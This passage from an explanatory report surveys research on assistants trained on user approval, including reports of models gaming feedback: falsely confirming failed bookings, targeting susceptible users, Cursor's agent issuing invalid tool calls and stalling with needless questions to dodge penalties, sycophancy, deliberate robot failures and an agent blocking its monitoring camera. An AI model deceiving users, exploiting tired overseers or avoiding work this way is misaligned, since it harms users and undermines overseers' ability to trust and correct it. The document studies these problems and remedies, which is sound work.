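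The planner used this model and the points to calculate that the robot should take the bottles first, then the can, and the glass last, an order nobody had programmed. A comparison planner that treated people's trust in the robot as constant started with the glass, the most valuable object.

In the online experiment, 201 people watched videos of the robot and chose whether to step in. Those assigned to the trust planner stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than those assigned to the comparison planner. In a second experiment, 20 people worked beside a real robot, ten with each planner. Nobody with the trust planner stepped in for the can, and they stepped in 71% less often for the glass than the comparison group. Teams with the trust planner scored significantly higher in both experiments.

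The order of requests therefore changed what people allowed, at least in this small task. It is less certain that trust was the reason. Average trust ratings over the task didn't differ significantly between the two groups, and the model that included trust fitted the original data only slightly better than one that didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones, which could have evened out the averages. In any case, people who had already seen the robot move several objects safely had good reason to let it take the glass.

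Those grounds were sound because the robot never failed in these experiments, though participants didn't know it wouldn't. Every intervention was unnecessary, as in the last column of the ten-request table. If the robot had been likely to drop the glass, the same sequence would have made people less likely to stop it when they most needed to.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues turned to that case, simulating a robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass. The planner now started with the glass, because people are most likely to step in at the beginning. When the team also allowed deliberate failures and lowered the reward for bottles, the robot reached for the can to gauge how much the person trusted it. If the person didn't step in, it dropped the bottles on purpose so that they would trust it less and intervene when it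 reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

The planner lowered the person's trust because the team lost 9 points for a broken glass. A score based on acceptance includes no such penalty unless somebody notices the damage and refuses the next request, so an assistant trained on that score has no reason to make its user more careful. Dropping bottles to influence someone is also deceptive, even if it protects the glass, and the person might not endorse it.

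### The loop that Mitchell and colleagues propose

The robot's planner had an explicit model of trust, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that an AI agent could end up exploiting its overseer without one. They write that the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads fluently. If the developer treats those approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The overseer then has less to judge by and exercises judgement less often, so the next approvals contain even less information.

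Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and it remains a hypothesis, though parts of it have support. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and Cursor retrains on acceptances. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. But they report no experiment in which training on tired people's approvals made an agent more likely to write summaries that weakened their review further. Experiments that train language models on user feedback bear on that link, but they can show that a model learns to please careless users without showing that it made those users careless.

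The loop might also work by increasing the number of requests. As the user's reflex rate rises, a suggestion can pass Cursor's 25% threshold with less endorsement. She then receives more requests and tires sooner, which may raise her reflex rate again.

Rejections counteract the incentive to change users for as long as users still make them, as they did when Cursor retrained Tab. A visible disaster can also make users attentive again.

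Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. A correlation alone wouldn't show why this happens, because tired people may ask for shorter answers. A developer could learn more by retraining the assistant for one randomly chosen group of users, leaving it unchanged for another, and comparing how its summaries and the users' review change over time in each group.

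### Giving no credit for later acceptance

One remedy is to train only on the immediate response, which makes ten large requests the better plan in the example. But an assistant often has to take steps that only help later, such as asking which contractor is available before proposing a date, and this training gives no credit for those either.

*MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses an overseer, either a person or another model, to supply the missing foresight. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval score. The overseer sets this score by estimating, without seeing the results, how much the action will help later. Training on the sum favours a preparatory step only if the overseer can see what it is for. An overseer who understood the architect's work would see no use in four trivial requests and would give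 them no approval.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes any incentive to set up future rewards, under a formal definition of incentive. They also tested it in three artificial settings. In one, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from its own rewrite. The setting was built so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning described the same finances more favourably or more sceptically depending on nationality, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch it. With MONA, the decisions no longer depended on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

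In a second setting, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led the model to write tests so easy that bad code passed them. A model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code according to independent tests. In both settings, the first action changed how the second was judged, as the trivial requests do when they change the architect.

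The drawback is that MONA can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Designers can recover some performance by lengthening the horizon by a few steps. But in the third setting, a small grid world where an agent could block the camera that monitored it, a longer horizon also made the agent more likely to do so. In early 2025, the team thought existing systems didn't need MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

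MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. The agent can still be rewarded for flattery or a misleading summary, and it even keeps an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval score. If the architect's own clicks supplied that score, the method would protect her attention from long-term plans but still reward the assistant for evading it in a single step.

The approval score has to remain a prediction, made without seeing the outcome. In one variant of the loan experiment, the team instead had a fixed model complete the task and based the score on the result, and the model in training again learned to convey nationality through its tone. A developer who rated an assistant's small requests by whether users later accepted large ones would make the same mistake.

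### Leaving the user's habits out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon and instead block one route by which an action can earn reward. They call part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily specify what it should be like and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and how carefully the architect reads her prompts would also qualify. Their objective rewards an action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action.

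If the default is to make large requests from the start, the architect's acceptance stays at 0.3. The second plan's four trivial requests still score nothing and its six large ones score 0.3 each, for a total of 1.8. That matches the number of endorsed actions and is less than the first plan's 3.0. But the second plan would still score 1.8 if the architect had endorsed 60% of the large initiatives all along, so the objective doesn't reward winning trust, even when the trust is deserved.

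It also doesn't stop an assistant from changing its user by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore need the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that side effects seldom harm it. Attention to permission prompts is unlikely to qualify, because repetition alone weakens it. The calculation also requires knowing how the user would have behaved under the default. Experiments can show this only for effects within a single time step, so a developer would otherwise need a causal model of the user, and the protection would depend on that model's accuracy.

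A penalty can discourage accidental changes too. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would shift its users' preferences. They penalised shifts outside a range they considered safe, which could be based on how preferences would have changed without the recommender's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

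A single penalty has to be larger when there are more requests. In the ten-request example, a penalty of 2 per unit of change in acceptance just cancels the gain, since 3.6 − 2 × 0.3 is 3.0. Over a hundred requests, four trivial ones would raise the score from 30 to 57.6, and the penalty would have to be 92 per unit to cancel the gain. Applying the penalty at every later request solves this, because the total penalty then grows with the gain.

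A penalty on changing the user also has to exempt good changes, or it will discourage them along with the bad ones. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive to change them, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. An assistant strongly penalized for any change might avoid showing the architect that a task was safe to delegate.

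### How retraining can restore the incentive

These remedies change what a single round of training rewards, but developers run many rounds and choose between the results. Suppose a company trains two versions of an assistant without crediting either for later acceptance, and one happens to send more trivial requests. The company gives each version to a separate group of users for a month and keeps the one with more accepted large initiatives. With the numbers from the example, it compares 3.0 with 3.6 and keeps the version that changed its users. The company's choice rewarded the change even though no single update did, much as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

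Usage data can also bring the incentive back. Overseers may notice in usage reports that large acceptances tend to follow small requests, and begin to approve of small requests for that reason. Their approval then depends on outcomes, which MONA has to avoid. Path-specific objectives and penalties both need an estimate of how users would behave without the assistant's influence, but after a year of use, the company may have few customers the assistant hasn't influenced. If the company estimates normal behaviour from its current users, an acceptance rate of 60% becomes the baseline and is no longer penalised.

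Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to counter this kind of selection. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so each one moves on before it can benefit from its changes. In the company's trial, users would switch between the two versions every day. The version that sends trivial requests would still be penalized for them, but the other version would get part of the resulting increase in acceptance.

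In the two simple tests, swapping brought failures down to nearly the level of plain learners, although agents in small populations with the shortest interval still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Swapping had no clear effect on the shift in the news simulation. The team thinks the method doesn't suit that setting, because the copies diverge and the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another. Personal assistants have the same problem, since what works for the architect may be wrong for the next user. A version that keeps changing users also loses what it has learned about each one unless that information is carried over. Swapping can only remove one version's advantage over another, so it can't help a company that trains one shared model on the total acceptances of all its users.

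### Which version of the user counts

In the ten-request example, the architect's standards stay fixed. But suppose that after a month of trivial requests she both clicks faster and has come to like leaving decisions to the assistant, so that on reflection she would endorse 60% of its large initiatives. The second plan then leads to 3.6 endorsed actions by her new standards and 1.8 by the standards she had in the first week.

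In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person's preferences as changing over time, partly in response to the AI system's actions. They show that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They also compare eight ways to define serving a person whose preferences change, and find that all eight either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious.

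Judging the assistant by the architect's first-week standards would remove anything it could gain by changing her, but it would also hold her to those standards after she had learned good reasons to delegate. Judging it by her final standards would reward any change that made her easier to satisfy. Using her standards at each moment has the same problem, because the assistant could change them early and benefit for the rest of the year. If every version of her had to agree, the assistant could do very little, and she would miss changes she would have welcomed.

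A shorter horizon helps only in part, according to Carroll, Foote and colleagues. It removes the gain from slowly changing the architect's standards, but the assistant may still change them as a side effect. If endorsement means agreement that she would still give after seeing the results, it depends on her later standards, which the assistant has influenced. To be properly informed, she would also have to know how her standards changed and what part the assistant played.

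## What training on user feedback has produced so far

Developers and researchers have trained several language models on users' reactions, real or simulated. Some of those models learned to flatter people, hide failures or avoid work that might go wrong. No published study appears to have shown that training an assistant on users' acceptance also led users to accept more initiative. This is much harder to show, because a study would have to find that the users had changed and that the assistant had caused the change.

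### A booking assistant that learned to lie

In an early controlled experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They reported the results in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

In each round, the current model talks to simulated users, and another language model rates its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The score is the average rating weighted by the probability the rater assigns to each one, so a 70% probability of an 8 and a 30% probability of a 5 give 7.1. The highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely,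 and the updated model starts the next round.

In one setting, simulated users wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event tickets. The assistant's booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned it. With training, the assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it talked them out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or it kept asking for details as though it had never tried to book.

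A user who gives a thumbs-up to a false confirmation accepts something they would never knowingly endorse. An email assistant trained the same way might tell the architect it had sent a reply when the message had bounced.

Real booking tools usually work, and people eventually find out if they have no ticket. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model. Their experiments had no real users, but they cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

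Another setting comes closer to user shaping. The simulated user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling online. Users who go ahead have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who took the risk. It raised its own later score by changing users' decisions, so this is user shaping in a simulation. But the designers built in the reward for doing so, and the decisions concerned the users' own behaviour rather than how much the assistant could do unasked.

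Williams and colleagues call the behaviour they found "feedback gaming". They considered the older term "feedback tampering", but thought it fitted deeper and more lasting changes to people, such as to their values. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, which would give an assistant more room to prepare a user for later requests. That training was unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than training over one or two turns. So the experiment doesn't show whether a language model would learn a slow strategy such as making small requests before large ones.

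### Targeting the users who can be influenced

The booking experiment assumed that every user would reward a false confirmation, which is reasonable because none of them could see the error. In a therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who were susceptible to influence. Each simulated user described a temptation, such as smoking or stealing. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement to give in, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else.

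In that experiment, notes about each user's character showed who was gullible, but the model could also learn to target susceptible users from less obvious clues. In one follow-up, half of the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In another follow-up, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

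A similar process could in principle teach an email assistant which users never read its permission prompts. It might then send riskier requests to those users and harmless ones to users who check. Nobody appears to have tested this with permission prompts. The pattern would be hard to detect in averages. If 2% of users received only bad requests and everyone else received only good ones, 2% of requests overall would be bad.

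Standard tests also missed the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A developer who read that reasoning might take the advice for an honest mistake.

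### Safety data and a model judge

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies that a developer might try. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

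They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried guiding its judgments with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In one variant, they trained the assistant against the rejected conversations. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

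In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge could see the tool's error and had been told that hiding it from the user was deceptive, but it often let this subtler behaviour through. The filter arguably made matters worse, because a user who has decided not to travel has no reason to suspect anything, while a traveller would soon discover a missing ticket.

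In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones. A filter can judge each conversation correctly and still leave a harmful pattern in the data. Similarly, an architect who rejected every obviously wrong email draft might still approve drafts that all promise slightly too much.

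### Cursor's agent learned to avoid blame

Companies also train on real users. Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on live user responses in a five-hour cycle that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts the responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline.

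Cursor compared versions of its agent by giving them to different users. The rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Persistence is a stricter measure than acceptance, because it excludes edits that the programmer accepts and then deletes. But an edit can also persist because nobody has read it, and a user who hasn't noticed a mistake won't complain about it.

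Cursor's agent, Composer, found two ways to avoid penalties. One was to deliberately issue invalid tool calls, the requests it uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. If a task has a 20% chance of earning 1 point and an 80% chance of losing 1, trying it has an expected reward of −0.6, whereas a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

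Composer also avoided penalties by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under the reward, asking more questions never stopped being advantageous. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a correction.

Training on user responses thus reduced the agent's initiative, whereas a reward that doesn't penalize unwanted actions increases it. An assistant that asks more often isn't necessarily safer, though, because needless questions wear down the user's attention.

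This kind of avoidance can raise the share of edits that persist. Suppose an agent makes 70 easy edits, of which 95% persist, and 30 risky ones, of which 60% persist. Overall, 84.5% persist. If it asks a question instead of making half of the risky edits, the figure rises to 88.8%, although the agent has made fewer edits and none of them are better. Cursor doesn't attribute its 2.28% gain to avoidance, and the gain may well reflect better code. But persistence is hard to interpret without knowing how many edits the agent attempted.

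Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done, and that every attempt to exploit the reward works as a bug report. This is fair for failures that users or monitoring can detect. Cursor caught the fall in editing because it tracked how often the agent edited. But if programmers gradually stopped reviewing the agent's work, more edits would persist and fewer people would complain, and both changes would look like progress.

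Cursor's account doesn't suggest that Composer changed its users. Both exploits relied on how Cursor calculated the reward. However, the company plans to learn from longer tasks and to tailor the agent to particular organisations. Tailoring would mean training repeatedly on the same people's responses, so their habits would make up more of what the agent learns from.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

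On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

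The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This is the company's early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

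Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval had therefore affected the model twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to release the result. OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

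OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That resembles the concern about user shaping, but the update lasted only a few days and OpenAI didn't report measuring whether users changed. The episode is good evidence that a model people like in a short trial can serve them badly. It provides little evidence about initiative, because an assistant can flatter someone without doing anything they didn't ask for.

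### What users rated highly in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated, privacy-protecting tools to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this work at Anthropic, so it is partly a company's study of its own product, though it reports unfavourable results.

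The researchers define a person as *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation had severe potential if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user let Claude make decisions in many parts of their life.

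Such conversations were rare. Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. The team also found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

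The cases of distorted action are the most similar to the architect's. People asked Claude to write messages to partners, relatives or former partners, sent them with little or no change, and sometimes regretted it at once. The summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me". Those who regretted it had accepted a draft that they didn't endorse after seeing the result. But people had asked for these messages, often repeatedly, so the study shows them handing over decisions rather than an assistant taking more initiative.

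Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whichever kind of distortion was involved. The share was also above average when a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted against their own values.

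This pattern fits the idea that people penalize harm only once they recognize it. But the last result partly follows from the method, because the classifier often identified such actions by the user's expression of regret, and a user who has just expressed it is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The ratings also cover whole conversations, so a user may have valued the sympathy or the clear answer and disliked the part the classifier flagged. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

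Training doesn't necessarily favour the behaviour that users rate highly. Developers often train a *preference model* on people's choices and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply that the model scored highest. Users who left ratings seemed to prefer disempowering replies, but selecting by the model's scores neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of such replies.

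Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the topics where it was already most common, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. Sharma and colleagues suggest that different people may have started leaving ratings, or that users may have become more comfortable seeking advice as they got used to Claude.

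If people did become more comfortable, the assistant may have caused that change. But the team examined each conversation separately and couldn't track individuals across conversations. The same rise would appear if no individual changed but more vulnerable people began to leave ratings.

### Assistants that learn when to offer help

A few recent projects train or test assistants on whether people accept unrequested help. They provide more direct evidence about initiative than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers.

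The most relevant example is Coco, the desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization*. It watches the user's screen, decides when to offer help, and adjusts those decisions based on whether the user engages with or rejects its offers. *Deep Personalization* recognises that these signals alone could teach Coco to offer less and less, because an assistant that stays silent never gets rejected. Coco therefore also looks back for moments when the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and counts it as a mistake if it had stayed silent just before.

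This correction pushes Coco towards more initiative based on a guess. Someone who repeats an operation may be practising it or may prefer to do it alone. The designers acknowledge that such moments are only possible openings for help, not confirmed preferences, and expect the user's later reactions to correct bad guesses.

On a benchmark with four simulated users, the correction and the other feedback made Coco more active. With one of the models tested, Coco recognised 49% of the moments that called for help, up from 17%. It also offered help at 25% of the moments when none was needed, up from 5%. The benchmark could measure how well Coco adapted to the simulated users, but their preferences were fixed, so it could not test whether users change in response to Coco.

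Ten real people then used Coco for a week. Its F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of the ten received no suggestion that they found helpful, and all six later did. At first sight, this is what successful learning looks like, but the score depends on the users as well as the assistant. It is

F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *D* + *R*)

where *T* is the number of suggestions that received a thumbs-up, *D* is the number the user dismissed or marked down, and *R* is the number of times the user asked for help when Coco had been silent.

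Suppose Coco makes 15 suggestions and the user asks for help 12 times. If the user likes 3 suggestions and dismisses 12, the score is 6/30, or 0.20. If the user likes 9 and dismisses 6, it is 18/36, or 0.50. The increase would be the same whether Coco made better suggestions or the user became easier to please. The score would also rise from 0.20 to 0.33 if the user still liked only 3 suggestions but stopped asking for help.

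Better timing is the more likely explanation for most of the gain. One of the designers examined what Coco had learned on their own computer. By the second day, it had learned to help when a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth, it helped when the user was filling in a "TODO" but stayed silent when they were scrolling through the document. A user who had only become less critical wouldn't have taught it that distinction. Still, this evidence comes from one person's computer, and the study had no comparison group whose assistant stayed the same. The designers also warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable patterns of behaviour.

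*Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that shares parts of this design. The agent adjusts its autonomy across sessions based on which commands its user approves or rejects and how the user edits and corrects its plans. Shukla surveyed 21 software engineers, who reported frustration with setting an agent's autonomy and said that the amount of oversight they wanted changed over time. These responses support the case for adjustable autonomy, but a survey can't show whether the agents caused the engineers' preferences to change.

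The *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) scores assistants by the responses of simulated users, who can accept a proposal, reject it or look for more information first. Users accepted 72.1% of Claude's proposals directly and rejected 7.8%, but accepted only 16.0% of Gemma's. The third option is useful because a user may need to check a proposal, for example when an assistant suggests a meeting before the user has read the email behind it. The designers treat a high rate of checking as a sign of bad timing, which is often right. But an assistant trained to reduce checking would also gain from users who approved without looking, so a lower rate of checking can reflect either better timing or less scrutiny.

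### Do people get used to more initiative?

One set of human judgments suggests that users don't simply get used to an assistant that does too much. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), participants judged simulated logs of an assistant's behaviour over a week. Their trust stayed high when the assistant took as much initiative as the user in the log wanted, and fell when it repeatedly did too much or too little. When its behaviour varied, trust fell and recovered accordingly. If they had to choose, participants preferred an assistant that made a suggestion when the user wanted it to act over one that acted when the user wanted a suggestion.

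If real users reacted like this, an assistant would have less to gain by gradually overstepping. But the participants were judging on behalf of a fictional user, and they could read in the logs what that user wanted. The architect has only her memory of what she wanted in the first week, and by the eighth she may no longer be sure.

In the same work, when immediate help would get in the way of the user's own work on the computer, offering to do it during idle time instead raised acceptance by 67.7 percentage points. This is a sensible way to avoid disturbing people, and it doesn't require their standards to change. Acceptance in real use could also rise because an assistant had found better times to help, so a rising rate alone doesn't show that the assistant has changed what users will accept.

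There is evidence that assistants can change people. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which talking to a sycophantic model about a real conflict made people less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* points to long-term research in which people's use and expectations of assistants developed with their daily routines. None of these findings is about people accepting more initiative from an assistant that learns from their acceptance.

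Simulations show that training on feedback can produce targeted deception, and OpenAI's experience suggests that it can contribute to flattery in a widely used product. At Cursor, a live system exploited flaws in its reward. The evidence is much weaker for user shaping, which would also require an assistant's training to have changed how people judge its next request. So far, anything similar has appeared only in simulations with built-in assumptions about users.

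A direct test would randomly give some people an assistant that learns from their responses and others one that stays the same. After a few months, both groups would switch to an identical assistant and receive the same requests for approval, including some that go too far. Any remaining difference in approval would come from the users. If each person saw one request that went too far, and the learning assistant had raised approval of it from 40% to 50%, the study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Coco's study had ten people and lasted a week. Companies that already give different versions to different users have enough people for such a test, but they would have to keep each person on the same version for months and measure more than acceptance.

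## Checking whether users endorse what they approved

After several months, the architect's assistant has hundreds of her approvals on file. To find out how many of the approved actions she endorses, its makers need evidence beyond her clicks and a clear idea of what they are looking for.

### What endorsement requires

By the earlier definition, users endorse what they approved if they gave it attention, had the relevant information, and still agree once they know the results. A fourth condition is that they had a real chance to refuse. The architect can't know everything, so the information condition should cover only facts that would have changed her answer. Her office's schedule would have changed her answer about the delivery date, but the client's job title probably wouldn't have.

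Refusal is a real option only if a user loses little besides the action she refuses. If saying no to one email halts the rest of the afternoon's correspondence, her approval may mean only that she prefers one doubtful email to none at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users reject a single action without ruling out the whole approach, or reject the approach while still allowing a single action. Users would then lose less by refusing, and the assistant would learn more from each refusal.

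Asking users whether they agree with a decision after they have seen the results needs some care, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. If the assistant books an outdoor site visit because the forecast is good and it rains, the architect may regret the visit and still think booking it was right. A reviewer should therefore ask her whether the assistant should have booked the visit, given what anyone could have known at the time.

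Asking people whether they feel in control doesn't show whether they endorse what they approved. Participants in Yan's experiment reported a high sense of control under all three arrangements, including the one that let through the most overreach. Even when they decided on every action themselves, the outcome matched the preference they had stated beforehand only about 75% of the time.

### When the assistant has changed the judge

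Suppose that after a year the architect meets all four conditions. She reads the requests, knows her schedule, could easily refuse, and is happy with the results. She says she is glad the assistant settles dates by itself, but she came to feel this way through months of trivial requests and reassuring summaries.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. Two addicts may both take a drug, though one wishes he didn't want it and the other is content with his craving. Likewise, an architect who clicks through every prompt may wish she checked more, or she may be content to delegate. A reviewer can ask her which it is. If she says she is content, that doesn't settle the matter, because the assistant may have produced her contentment as well as her habit. Frankfurt accepted in later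 work that endorsement could arise this way, and held that what matters is whether a person identifies with a desire, whatever caused it.

Jon Elster thought the cause of a preference does matter. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences *adaptive* when they adjust to the available options without the person noticing. He contrasted them with tastes people cultivate on purpose and with changes that come from learning. What people have learned tends to last when the old options return, but the fox may want the grapes again as soon as he can reach them.

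The assistant's makers could test this by making drafts quick and easy to check for a month and seeing whether the architect still prefers to delegate. The test can mislead, because even if delegating was a mistake, she may still prefer it out of habit, or because she is out of practice and finds checking unpleasant.

A third answer is to judge how the user changed as well as the result. In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to how that was happening. Imagine two architects who approve nearly everything and are satisfied. One received a monthly list of the assistant's mistakes and saw that there were few. The other received summaries that left the mistakes out. The first could learn everything about how she came to trust the assistant and still trust it, but the second probably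 couldn't.

The person judging the process has already been through it, and a year of trust may incline her to forgive the missing mistakes. The standard can also be too strict, since people pick up many harmless preferences through repetition or accident, including some of their trust in colleagues. And a bad process can have a good result. If tiredness pushed the architect into delegating and her office now runs better, she has reason to keep the arrangement, but the assistant's makers still shouldn't reward it for tiring her.

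Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test is close to Frankfurt's question. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic also considers how the person was influenced, and treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

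The disclosure test would count against summaries that hide failures. It helps less with changes nobody intended, such as users paying less attention because the prompts all look alike. Claude also has to predict what a person would say on reflection, and will seldom find out whether it was right. Developers can use the checks below to find out.

### Reviewing a random sample later

Each month, a program could pick 50 actions the architect approved at random and show her each one and what followed. She would say whether the assistant should have taken it. The sample has to be random because a review of complaints would cover only the mistakes she had already noticed.

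The acceptance rate alone can't separate endorsement from reflexive approval, but this review can. Let *A* be the share of proposals she accepts, and *v* the share of reviewed approvals that she endorses. If she accepts everything she endorses, she endorses a share *Av* of all proposals, and her reflex rate is

*A*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *Av*)

If she accepts 97% of proposals and endorses 45 of the 50 in the sample, then *v* is 0.9 and her reflex rate is 0.097/0.127, or about 76%. The share she doesn't endorse is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%, so her reflex rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 88%. That is imprecise, but it rules out her catching most bad requests.

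People can recognise afterwards that they checked too little. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues studied 12 users of AI agents, who accepted plausible results without checking them thoroughly and realised this only in retrospect. Many people already look back at an agent's work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of practitioners said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they read its logs or reasoning.

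A review of old approvals can fail the way the approvals did, because it gives the architect fifty more items to judge every month and she may click through those too. If the assistant writes the descriptions she reviews, she can judge only what it included. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions. Some consequences never appear in any log, such as the client taking offence at an email and quietly hiring someone else.

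### Feedback after the consequences

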